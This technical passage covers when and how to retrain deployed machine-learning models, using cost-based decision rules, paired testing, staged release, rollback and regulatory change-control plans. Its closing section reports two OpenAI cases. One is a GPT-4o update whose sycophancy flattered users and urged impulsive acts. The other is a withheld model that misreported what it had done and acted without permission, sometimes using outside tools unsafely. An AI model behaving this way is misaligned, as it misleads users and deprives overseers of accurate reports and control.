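The higher accuracy on the Electricity data is real, but a one-line rule that repeats the last answer achieves it without any retraining. The higher accuracy also depends on knowing the previous answer before making the next prediction. The insurer learns the right decision days later, and one customer's claim is a poor predictor of the next customer's, so neither random alarms nor repeating the last answer would help.

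A fair comparison should therefore include the rule that repeats the last known answer, and make each label available only when it would arrive in practice. It should also compare triggered updates with the same number of updates made at random or regular times, using the same training data. If the triggered updates do no better, the trigger's alarms add nothing useful. Researchers can test a detector directly by measuring its false alarms and detection delay on data with known changes.

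Frequent updating can still work well when the model can't gain much by copying the last patient's outcome. In the study of the children's emergency department in Perth, the model had to predict at least a week of admissions after each update. Williams and colleagues found that without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while with weekly retraining it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. The hospital needed to update the model, but monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly retraining, so most of the weekly updates were unnecessary.

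*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* argues that teams with enough capacity don't need to limit how often they retrain. That is reasonable when they keep enough old data, the predictions don't affect the outcomes, and releases take little work.

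## Weighing the two costs in a decision rule

Suppose the insurer's error rate has risen to 13%, and a trial model suggests that retraining would lower it by 0.6 percentage points. An update costs $60,000, mostly in staff time for rebuilding, testing and approval. At $20 per wrong decision, it would save

0.006 × 100,000 × $20 = $12,000 a week

The update therefore pays for itself after five weeks in use. If the shift lasts only three weeks after the release, the update saves $36,000, leaving the insurer with a net loss of $24,000.

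The team may also be unsure whether the harm is real. Let p be the probability that it is, K the cost of the update, and L the loss that the update would avoid if the harm is real. Updating costs K in either case and saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when

pL > K, or p > K / L

Katz states this rule as the "churn cost" divided by the "bias cost". The churn cost includes computing, staff time and the risk of a bad release, and the bias cost is the loss from keeping an out-of-date model.

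If the harm would last ten weeks after the release, L is $120,000 and p has to exceed 50%. In the earlier example of a label-free monitor, an alarm alone meant a 28% chance of real harm, and a positive result from a fresh sample raised it to 86%. The insurer should therefore update after the positive sample but not after only the alarm. If the harm would last less than five weeks, K is larger than L and the threshold is above 100%, so even certainty that the harm is real would not justify the update.

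### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of L, which should include only the loss that the new model would recover. If the team counted the whole three-point rise, it would expect the update to break even in one week instead of five.

L also depends on how long the shift will last, which nobody knows. The next table assumes that the shift has the same chance of ending each week and that the insurer needs five weeks to rebuild and approve a model.

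| Chance of ending each week | Expected weeks of benefit if the new model were ready now | Expected weeks of benefit if it takes five weeks | Expected saving if it takes five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 15.5 | $186,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.9 | $71,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.6 | $20,000 |

If the shift has a 10% chance of ending, the update barely covers its cost, and at 20% it loses $40,000 on average. Katz argues that a team doesn't need to know in advance whether a shift is temporary, because the evidence for a shift fades if the shift reverses quickly. That helps with very short shifts, but strong evidence that a shift has happened is not evidence that it will last. An eight-week storm season, for example, would give the insurer plenty of evidence of a shift but end before the new model was ready.

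The third omission is the value of waiting for more labels. Suppose p is 60%, updating now would prevent ten weeks of harm if the harm is real, and extra hand checks would show within a week whether it is. Updating now gains 0.6 × $120,000 − $60,000 = $12,000 on average. If the team waits, it updates only if the harm is real and gets nine weeks of benefit, so it gains 0.6 × ($108,000 − $60,000) = $28,800 on average. Waiting is better as long as the extra checks cost less than $16,800.

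In general, the week's wait loses $12,000 if the harm is real and avoids a pointless $60,000 update if it isn't. Updating at once is better only if

p × $12,000 > (1 − p) × $60,000, or p > 60 / (60 + 12) = 83%

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, writes the threshold in this form, dividing the loss from updating wrongly by the sum of that loss and the loss from waiting wrongly. When the choice is to update now or never, the loss from waiting wrongly is L − K and the formula reduces to K / L, which is 50% here. Real hand checks would leave some doubt, so the right threshold for the insurer is between 50% and 83%.

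When the harm can vary in size, Katz's version of the rule is to update if the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of the update. If the insurer applied this rule weekly, it would never update, even if the shift were permanent, because the expected weekly loss of $12,000 is less than the $60,000 cost of the update. If it applied the rule quarterly, the expected loss would be $156,000, and it would update. Katz acknowledges that the rule covers only the next period and that a full treatment could change the threshold.

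*A Stitch in Time* (Liebman, Zavesky and Stone, 2018) describes a system that examines a sample of each new batch of data and chooses whether to keep the model, adapt it or retrain it from scratch. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the action with the highest expected value over all future batches, where correct predictions add value and updates subtract it. In the paper's experiments, the system did better than two drift detectors.

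However, estimating the loss from waiting each time doesn't always lead to better decisions than using an ordinary alarm tuned to the costs. Katz compared several rules in simulations of a linear model, with 72 combinations of shift type, shift frequency and update cost, after tuning each rule to the costs on separate simulated data. A rule that estimated the loss from waiting and compared it with the cost of updating had total costs 20% lower than the best fixed schedule but 16% higher than a CUSUM alarm. A plain threshold on how far the deployed model lagged behind a continuously updated copy did best, with total costs 32% lower than the schedule and 2.5% lower than CUSUM.

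### Return on investment

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, proposed judging an update as a company judges an investment:

return on investment = gain from the update / cost of the update

To measure the gain, they keep the old model running in the background until the next update and compare the two models' losses on the same cases. The cost covers computing, predictions delayed during the update, labels, and sending data to the server. It includes the cost of being able to update, such as storing recent data and running a change detector, even in periods without an update. If gain and cost are both in dollars, the insurer's update has a return of 0.6 after three weeks, 1 after five and 2 after ten.

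They tested the idea on eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor, where a model had to predict how active the catalyst still was. Updating every hour gave the most accurate predictions, but updating every 54 hours gave the highest return. They counted only computing costs and assumed the others were zero. They measured the gain by how much prediction error fell, not in money, so the test doesn't show whether any update was worth its cost.

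A schedule with a lower return can also be more profitable. Suppose the insurer can recalibrate its classifier for $5,000 and save $25,000, or retrain it for $60,000 and save $180,000. Recalibration saves five times its cost and retraining only three times, but retraining leaves the insurer $120,000 better off, compared with $20,000 for recalibration. Similarly, if computing is cheap and a bad prediction can spoil a batch of chemicals, the factory may do better by updating every hour.

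The return on an update can be measured only afterward, too late to help decide whether to make that update. Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest tracking the return over time and updating less often when it stays low, which works if the next few updates are likely to resemble the last few.

### Estimating the cost of a stale model

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) goes further by introducing CARA, an algorithm that decides whether to retrain. The paper distinguishes between labelled data, which a model can learn from, and queries, the unlabelled cases it has to predict. If an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats is no reason to retrain.

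CARA estimates the model's loss on a query q from its errors on similar labelled cases:

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) Σ sim(q, x) ℓ(M, x, y)

Here M is the model, D is a batch of labelled cases (x, y), ℓ is the loss, and sim(q, x) is close to 1 for cases like the query and close to 0 for very different ones. Adding this up over all current queries gives the absolute staleness cost. That cost can rise simply because customers are asking about harder cases, which retraining on unchanged data wouldn't help. CARA therefore subtracts the same sum calculated on the data the model was trained on:

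relative staleness cost = Ψ(current queries, current data, M) − Ψ(current queries, training data, M)

An administrator sets the retraining cost, κ, in the same units. If retraining takes five seconds and κ is 150, the administrator considers those five seconds as costly as 150 wrong predictions. There are three versions of the algorithm:

- **Threshold.** Retrain when the current staleness cost reaches a set level.
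- **Cumulative.** Add up the staleness costs since the last retraining, and retrain when the total reaches a set level.
- **Periodic.** Retrain after a fixed number of batches.

CARA replays past data to find the level or interval that would have minimised the sum of staleness and retraining costs, and then keeps that setting. This assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones. The method also assumes that similar cases have similar labels. It assigns no staleness cost to a newly retrained model, as if retraining removed the whole increase in errors. For the insurer's harder winter claims, it would estimate a gain of about three percentage points when retraining recovers only one. A flexible model also makes few errors on its own training data, so the relative cost can be positive even without a shift.

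Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA on three real datasets and several artificial ones. The table shows how much each rule's total cost exceeded that of the ideal schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs. They computed the ideal schedule with full knowledge of the future. The fourth rule needs no tuning and retrains whenever the current staleness cost reaches κ.

| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
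|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, periodic | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Staleness reaches κ | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

The threshold version was consistently good, but the untuned rule was nearly as good, so most of the benefit came from comparing staleness with retraining cost rather than from tuning. The two drift detectors did badly because they retrained just as often when retraining was expensive. On the electricity data, they cost far more than never retraining.

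The comparison favours CARA, because the total cost includes CARA's own estimate of staleness rather than the errors the models made. According to the paper's abstract, CARA was more accurate than the detectors on real data, but its accuracy averaged over the retraining costs was no higher than theirs on any of the three datasets. On the forest data, the threshold version of CARA was right on 66% of queries with 17 retrainings, and ADWIN was right on 80% with 43. Whether ADWIN's extra accuracy was worth 26 more retrainings depends on κ.

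### Forecasting the cost of each schedule

CARA has to see data from the current period before it can estimate staleness. Regol and colleagues instead forecast how accurate the present model and its possible replacements will be in future periods. They add up the cost of a whole schedule of updates over T periods:

C = eN × (α × number of updates + Σ error rate in period t)

Here e is the cost of an error, N is the number of predictions in each period, and α is the cost ratio:

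α = cost of one update / (eN)

The insurer's eN is $20 × 100,000 = $2 million a week, so its α is $60,000 / $2 million = 0.03. An update is worthwhile if the weekly reductions in error rate add up to more than three percentage points while it is in use. A reduction of 0.6 points a week reaches exactly three points after five weeks, the same break-even point as before. α depends on the length of a period, and with four-week periods it would be 0.0075.

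Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), has three steps:

1. Collect the error rates of past models on the datasets that came after them. In the main experiments, seven past periods gave 21 such error rates.
2. Fit a simple linear regression that predicts an error rate from four inputs: when the model was trained, when it is used, the time between the two, and how much the average features changed between the two latest datasets. Turn each prediction into a range of possible error rates.
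3. Combine these ranges into a range of total costs for updating now and another for keeping the model, including the cost of later updates under the same rule. Choose the option whose 95th percentile is lower.

The 95th percentile is the cost that an option has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose that over ten weeks the insurer's total cost would have a median of $2.54 million and a 95th percentile of $2.60 million with an update, and a median of $2.50 million and a 95th percentile of $2.75 million without one. The update's median is $40,000 higher, but UPF would choose it because its 95th percentile is $150,000 lower. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median reduced total costs by between 0.3% and 4% on five of six datasets and increased them by 0.7% on the sixth, the electricity data.

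The ranges may be too narrow, because UPF treats its forecasting errors in different periods as unrelated. If each weekly forecast is typically off by one percentage point, unrelated errors partly cancel and the insurer's ten-week total is off by about $63,000. If an unexpected shift makes every forecast wrong by one point in the same direction, the total is off by $200,000. UPF refits the regression whenever new results arrive, but it plans later updates using today's forecasts, so it leaves out the value of what could be learned by waiting.

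### A limit on useful updates

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of updates in the best schedule, r*, which is meant to show whether retraining is worth considering at all:

r* ≤ T − √(α / L)

In this formula, L is the largest difference in error rate, on any dataset, between models trained in two successive periods. The proof shows that going from r updates to r + 1 can save at most L(T − r)², so once that is less than α, another update can't be worthwhile.

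A small case shows how loose this limit is. Suppose the insurer plans for eight weeks, and a model's error rate rises by one percentage point for every week since it was trained. L is then 0.01, α is 0.03, and the formula allows up to six updates. Each extra point of error costs $20,000 a week. With the best timing for each number of updates, and ignoring the time it takes to prepare them, the costs are:

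| Updates | Cost of extra errors | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $720,000 | $0 | $720,000 |
| 1 | $320,000 | $60,000 | $380,000 |
| 2 | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $80,000 | $240,000 | $320,000 |
| 6 | $40,000 | $360,000 | $400,000 |

Two or three updates are best, which is at most half the number the formula allows. The first update saves $400,000 in errors, so retraining isn't worthwhile if an update costs more than that, but the formula rules it out only above $980,000. Regol and colleagues found a similar gap on one of their artificial datasets, where the ideal schedule included no retraining once α reached about 0.5, while the formula ruled it out only above 0.96.

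The published formula can also be too strict. If an update cost only $10,000, updating every week would cost $80,000, and skipping one update would save $10,000 but add $20,000 in error costs. The best schedule has eight updates, but the formula allows only seven. The proof supports a limit one higher, T + 1 − √(α / L), which fixes this problem but loosens the limit further. In practice, an operator would learn more from a table like the one above, based on its own estimate of how fast the model gets worse.

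### Results on seven datasets

Regol and colleagues compared UPF with CARA and three drift detectors: ADWIN, KSWIN and FHDDM, which monitors the model's accuracy. They ran every method over eight future periods and a range of α values. The next table shows how much each method's total cost exceeded the ideal schedule's, averaged over that range. For CARA and the detectors, it shows the best version on each dataset, which an operator couldn't have picked in advance.

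| Dataset | UPF | Best CARA version | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| Flight delays (airplanes) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Fake reviews | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Top game reviews | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| Artificial covariate shift | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Artificial concept shift | 6.5% | 15.8% | 20.1% |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly but significantly better on the seventh, the airplanes data. On three of the six, UPF's advantage over CARA was less than half a percentage point. The clearest gains were on the wildlife photographs, the electricity prices and the artificial concept shift. Regol and colleagues had to adapt CARA for this comparison, and used its absolute staleness cost instead of the relative one.

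They give more detail for the electricity data, on which simply repeating the last answer is right 85% of the time:

| Method | α = 0.9: updates | α = 0.9: accuracy | α = 0.9: cost | α = 0.1: updates | α = 0.1: accuracy | α = 0.1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% level) | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.0 | 65% | 2.78 | 0.33 | 66% | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
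| Ideal schedule | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |

At α = 0.9, the cost of an update is so high that the ideal schedule has none, and UPF made 0.1 on average. UPF's small advantage over CARA at this setting is not evidence of better decisions, because the methods were probably run on different samples. Neither CARA nor the ideal schedule made any updates, so their costs would have been equal on the same data, but the table gives 2.78 for CARA and 2.68 for the ideal schedule.

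At α = 0.1, UPF did better than the other methods, but it made only 2.5 updates, compared with 5.6 in the ideal schedule, and its cost was 16% higher than the ideal. For the insurer, an α of 0.1 would mean a $200,000 update, and an α of 0.9 would mean a $1.8 million update. The insurer's actual α is 0.03, so updates are cheap and UPF may make too few of them. On the game reviews, UPF made about the right number of updates when α was low, but it chose the wrong times and did worse than simpler methods that updated more often.

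UPF needs little history. With two past periods instead of seven, its cost was 3% higher than CARA's on the electricity data, but CARA's cost was 1.5 times UPF's on the artificial concept shift and 2.7 times UPF's on the artificial covariate shift.

### Who sets the cost ratio

All these methods need someone to state how the cost of an update compares with the cost of an error. Researchers often assume a figure. Sadeghian and colleagues, for example, set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of retraining, and that of a rollback at 20%. In a company, the people who know the two costs may work in different departments. The insurer's data team pays for the $60,000 update, while its claims department deals with the wrong decisions.

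Rough figures may be enough. Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. If the harm will last 30 weeks after the release, the insurer's update saves $360,000, and it is still worthwhile even if an error costs only $10 and the update costs $120,000. If the harm will last ten weeks, either change alone removes the whole gain, so the team should spend more time on the estimates.

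Regol and colleagues tested UPF with wrong values of α and found that only a large mistake raised the total cost by more than 1%. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. But they ran this test on the game reviews, where the best drift detector's total cost was only 1.5% higher than the ideal schedule's. A wrong α could matter much more on data where the timing of updates makes a bigger difference.

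A team can also compare whole schedules without settling on an exact cost per update. If a schedule ignores costs, its total cost rises linearly with the price of an update, so Sadeghian and colleagues calculate the price at which one schedule becomes cheaper than another. Suppose a replay of the insurer's records shows that monthly updates prevent 20,000 more errors a year than quarterly ones. Those errors cost $400,000, and the monthly schedule has eight more updates, so it is better if an update costs less than $50,000. The team then only has to agree on whether an update costs more or less than that.

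The performance of their own three-response policy also depended on the cost of an update. When that cost was low, policies that retrained frequently did better. At higher costs, the three-response policy outperformed detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and never retraining on four of 13 data streams, but only within a limited range of costs for each stream.

If each update costs almost nothing, the choice of rule may hardly matter. Dasari found that when a linear model learned from every new labelled case, no schedule or trigger for retraining it did meaningfully better than never retraining. The result assumed that labels arrived immediately, and a company that has to approve every change couldn't update the model after each case.

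### Costs that the average hides

A single cost per error treats all errors alike. Suppose one wrong decision in a million leads to a $20 million loss, for example because the insurer delays an urgent repair and a building collapses. With 13,000 wrong decisions a week, that would happen about once every 18 months. Such losses would add $20 to the average cost of an error, which would double the update's saving to $24,000 a week and make the update worthwhile even for a three-week shift. The weekly hand checks find only about 65 errors, so they would almost never include such a case.

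This calculation assumes that the update prevents rare disasters as often as ordinary errors, but a new model could make disasters more common. One extra disaster every 30 years would cost about $12,800 a week on average, more than the $12,000 the update saves by preventing ordinary errors. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk from a few thousand labels. The insurer should therefore set separate limits for the most serious kinds of error and enforce them regardless of the cost ratio, for example by always sending urgent repairs to an examiner.

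The $20 also includes only the insurer's own costs. If a wrong decision costs the customer another $30 in lost time or borrowed money, the update saves the insurer and its customers a combined $30,000 a week. If the shift lasts three weeks, updating would lose the insurer $24,000 but produce a combined gain of $30,000. An operator that minimises its own costs would leave the model alone. The team can include customers' losses in e, but the operator may have little reason to do so unless customers can leave, complain effectively or sue.

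Forecasts are least reliable for a shift unlike any in the past. UPF learns from the error rates of earlier models, and CARA tunes its thresholds on earlier data. If the insurer's models have always got worse slowly, neither method has a basis for predicting the effect of a new kind of fraud or a new rule on slow leaks. A simple break-even calculation is probably a better guide for such a shift because it needs no history of similar shifts, though it still needs an estimate of what the update would recover. The team can then ask people who understand the cause whether the shift is likely to last at least five weeks after the new model's release.

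## Testing an updated model before it replaces the old one

A break-even calculation relies on a forecast of what a new model would recover, but the team can measure the gain once it has built the model. An alarm should therefore start a comparison of the old and new models rather than an automatic release. Davis and colleagues recommend further review by the analysts or by whoever governs the model if an update fails to bring performance back to an acceptable level.

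### Testing both models on the same cases

Suppose the insurer's error rate has risen to 13% and the team has retrained the classifier. The team sets aside 2,000 recent hand-checked claims (four weeks of checks) that neither model was trained on, then runs the old and new models on all of them.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,680 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 170 |

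The old model is wrong on 260 claims (13%) and the new one on 230 (11.5%). The new model fixes 90 errors and makes 60 new ones, for a net gain of 1.5 percentage points. The other 1,850 claims don't help to decide which model is better, because both models are right or both are wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the 150 remaining claims would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses that fact:

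z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) ≈ 2.4

Chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 1.4% of the time. If the team had tested each model on its own sample of 2,000 claims and found the same two error rates, z would be 1.4, and chance would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. Testing both models on the same claims helps because an unusually hard batch affects both.

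The gain is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.7 points. At 1.5 points, the new model would prevent 1,500 wrong decisions a week and recover its $60,000 cost in two weeks. At 0.3 points, recovering the cost would take ten weeks.

The new model also produces negative flips on 3% of claims. Each week it would correct about 4,500 decisions and introduce about 3,000 new errors. An examiner can read all 60 of the new errors in the sample in a day or two. If several involve urgent repairs, the insurer's separate limit on serious errors should block the release despite the better average.

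The sample should leave out the weeks that set off the alarm, because of regression to the mean. Trying many candidates on the same claims can also make a new model look better than it is. If ten candidates are no better than the old model, the chance that at least one reaches a z of 2 by luck can be as high as 20%. The team should choose a candidate using one sample and test it on another.

### Silent running, limited release and rollback

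A test on stored claims can miss faults that occur only in live use, such as a field that is still empty when the model makes its prediction. The next step is therefore to run the new model silently on every live claim. The system records its predictions, but the old model still makes the decisions. Solozobov gives the example of the payment company Adyen, which runs "ghost" models this way.

Silent running reveals how often the models disagree without any labels, and it can make the hand checks far more informative. The insurer's classifier has only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, one of them is right. The gain is then

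gain = churn × (share of disagreements the new model wins − share it loses)

In the example, the gain is 7.5% × (60% − 40%) = 1.5 points. The models would disagree on about 7,500 claims a week. If staff checked 500 of those, chosen at random, the standard error of the gain would be 0.33 points, compared with 0.61 for the 2,000 claims in the paired test. Matching the smaller error would take about 6,700 checks drawn at random from all claims. The checkers should not know which model gave which answer. The team also needs to check some claims on which the models agree, to estimate how many both get wrong.

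Silent running can't show how people respond to the new model, since nobody acts on its answers. Examiners might trust it too much, or customers might appeal more often. The insurer can find out by letting the new model decide a random 5% of claims. Solozobov describes a similar industry practice, in which a firm runs two or three candidate models in parallel and sends each a fraction of live cases.

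A limited release mainly protects against large failures. If a hidden fault made the new model wrong on 30% of claims, it would cause 850 extra errors a week with the model deciding 5% of claims, compared with 17,000 after a full release. A limited release is poor at measuring small differences, because with the 500 weekly checks split evenly between claims decided by each model, the difference in error rates would have a standard error of three percentage points. The team can continue the more precise paired comparison by silently running the old model on the claims that the new one decides.

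After a full release, the team should keep the old model ready for a rollback. It should decide beforehand which results would require one and who can order it. A rollback would return the insurer to an error rate of 13%, not 10%, because the shift is still there. Solozobov also lists milder responses that might come first, such as more manual review or a more cautious decision policy.

Users can help find problems if they know about the update. Davis and colleagues mention a surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates, along with a notice to expect changes in its predictions and a request to report any concerns.

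### How repeated approvals can make a model worse

A test that works for one update can fail over a series of them. Suppose the insurer releases every new model unless it is significantly worse than the current one. If a new model is really 0.5 points worse, it would pass a paired test like the one above about 80% of the time, because the loss is smaller than the standard error. Ten such losses, each too small to detect reliably, would raise the error rate from 10% to 15% and cause 5,000 more wrong decisions a week.

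Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in updates to medical software. They called an update acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was more than five points worse, and at least one of them was better. They compared six policies:

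- **Fixed.** Keep the first model.
- **Blind.** Approve every update.
- **Reset.** Test each update against the latest approved model.
- **Baseline.** Test each update against the first model.
- **BAC** (bad approval count). Test each update against every model approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to 0.2.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios). Work like BAC, but allow more testing after a model has proved better than the previous benchmark.

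Each new test under BAC and BABR uses up part of the permitted error. Under BAC, that part becomes available again only when the test drops out of the window. Both methods compare a candidate with the oldest approved model first and stop as soon as the candidate fails a comparison.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, the proposed models improved for 15 periods and then alternated between worsening and improving. In the third, each proposed model was four points better than the current model on both measures.

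| Policy | Declining proposals: final | Mixed proposals: final | Improving proposals: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Under Reset, the model lost about seven points of sensitivity in the first simulation, and nearly as much specificity. Baseline prevented this because it always compared updates with the first model. But in the second simulation, the model lost much of its earlier improvement under Baseline, because an update could be worse than the current model and still easily outperform the first one. BAC and BABR avoided both problems, but they improved the model more slowly when every proposed update was a large improvement.

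A fixed reference limits how much worse the model can get than the original, but it doesn't protect later gains. Suppose the insurer allows an update to be at most one percentage point worse than the original model, which had an error rate of 10%. If an early update lowers the rate to 7%, later ones could raise it to 11%. Adding a comparison with the latest model would slow this increase but not prevent it, since each step could be small. Adding a comparison with the best earlier version would limit the error rate to 8%, apart from mistakes in the tests. The insurer should therefore keep the reference fixed until a new version has clearly proved better, then use that version as the reference.

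Feng and colleagues designed their policies for a population that doesn't change, but the insurer is updating its model because of a shift. They tested this weakness in another simulation, in which each proposed model was worse on average than the current one but better at certain times. BAC approved some of these models while they looked good. Its final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first model.

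To reduce this problem, the team should run the reference models on current claims instead of relying on their old error rates. Otherwise, easy summer claims could hide a decline, and hard winter claims could make a good update look bad. If performance is seasonal, the comparison should include claims from different seasons. If a shift has ruined the original model, an update could beat it and still perform poorly, so the insurer also needs a fixed limit on the error rate.

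Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely without rejecting or delaying many good updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get planned updates authorised in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their expected benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, validating and releasing them.

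The guidance isn't binding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the FDA's December 2024 version, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law.

The 2024 version separates the decision to retrain a model from the decision to release it. A plan should state what triggers retraining, such as an observed drift or a certain amount of new data, and what triggers an evaluation of the retrained model. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance and compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If the new version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for a rollback, and how a maker that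 reuses its test data will keep developers from learning too much about that data.

Comparing an updated model with the original device limits bio-creep, but a model tested against two references can still lose later gains, as described above. A maker could prevent this by also comparing the update with its best earlier version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it without a new application. But if the model turns out to predict instability in advance, the maker has to apply again if it wants to advertise that. In another example, the maker of ventilator software needs a new application because it carried out a planned update but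 had to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its plan.

These rules affect whether an update is worth making. An update within the plan needs only the agreed tests, while one outside it must also wait for a review, so the same loss of performance may justify the first but not the second. A maker may therefore choose a planned retraining over a better repair that the plan doesn't cover. To reduce this risk, the plan should include the repairs the maker is most likely to need.

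The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that either affects the system's compliance and wasn't planned in the provider's initial assessment, or alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the initial assessment and its technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

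Routine retraining is therefore not automatically a substantial modification, but unplanned retraining could be if, for example, it affects the required level of accuracy. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on a provider's obligations. The insurer's classifier probably falls outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not property claims.

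The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

### Two updates at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

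The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in a limited release seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

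Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk with the new model at length. In this case, some of them warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The limited release probably failed as a safeguard because it measured how well users liked the updated model. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The limited release relied partly on such ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well. A larger sample would have made the misleading result more certain without correcting it.

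OpenAI had also tested the changes one at a time. In its early assessment, each had looked beneficial, but together they may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its guidance, the FDA addresses this risk by asking for tests of each change separately and all changes together.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, which limited the damage while engineers prepared a full rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the faulty model.

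Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to its staff's impressions, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. This is OpenAI's own account and includes no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become, but it is unusually specific about the evidence the company had and how the company weighed it.

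In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

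OpenAI required the model to be honest and stay within permitted limits, however capable it was, much as the insurer would block a more accurate classifier that mishandled urgent repairs. Because OpenAI withheld the model, users had to wait for its improvements while the company worked on making later models safer. The press reports give no test scores, so they don't show how much worse the model was or whether OpenAI had decided which results it would accept before seeing them.
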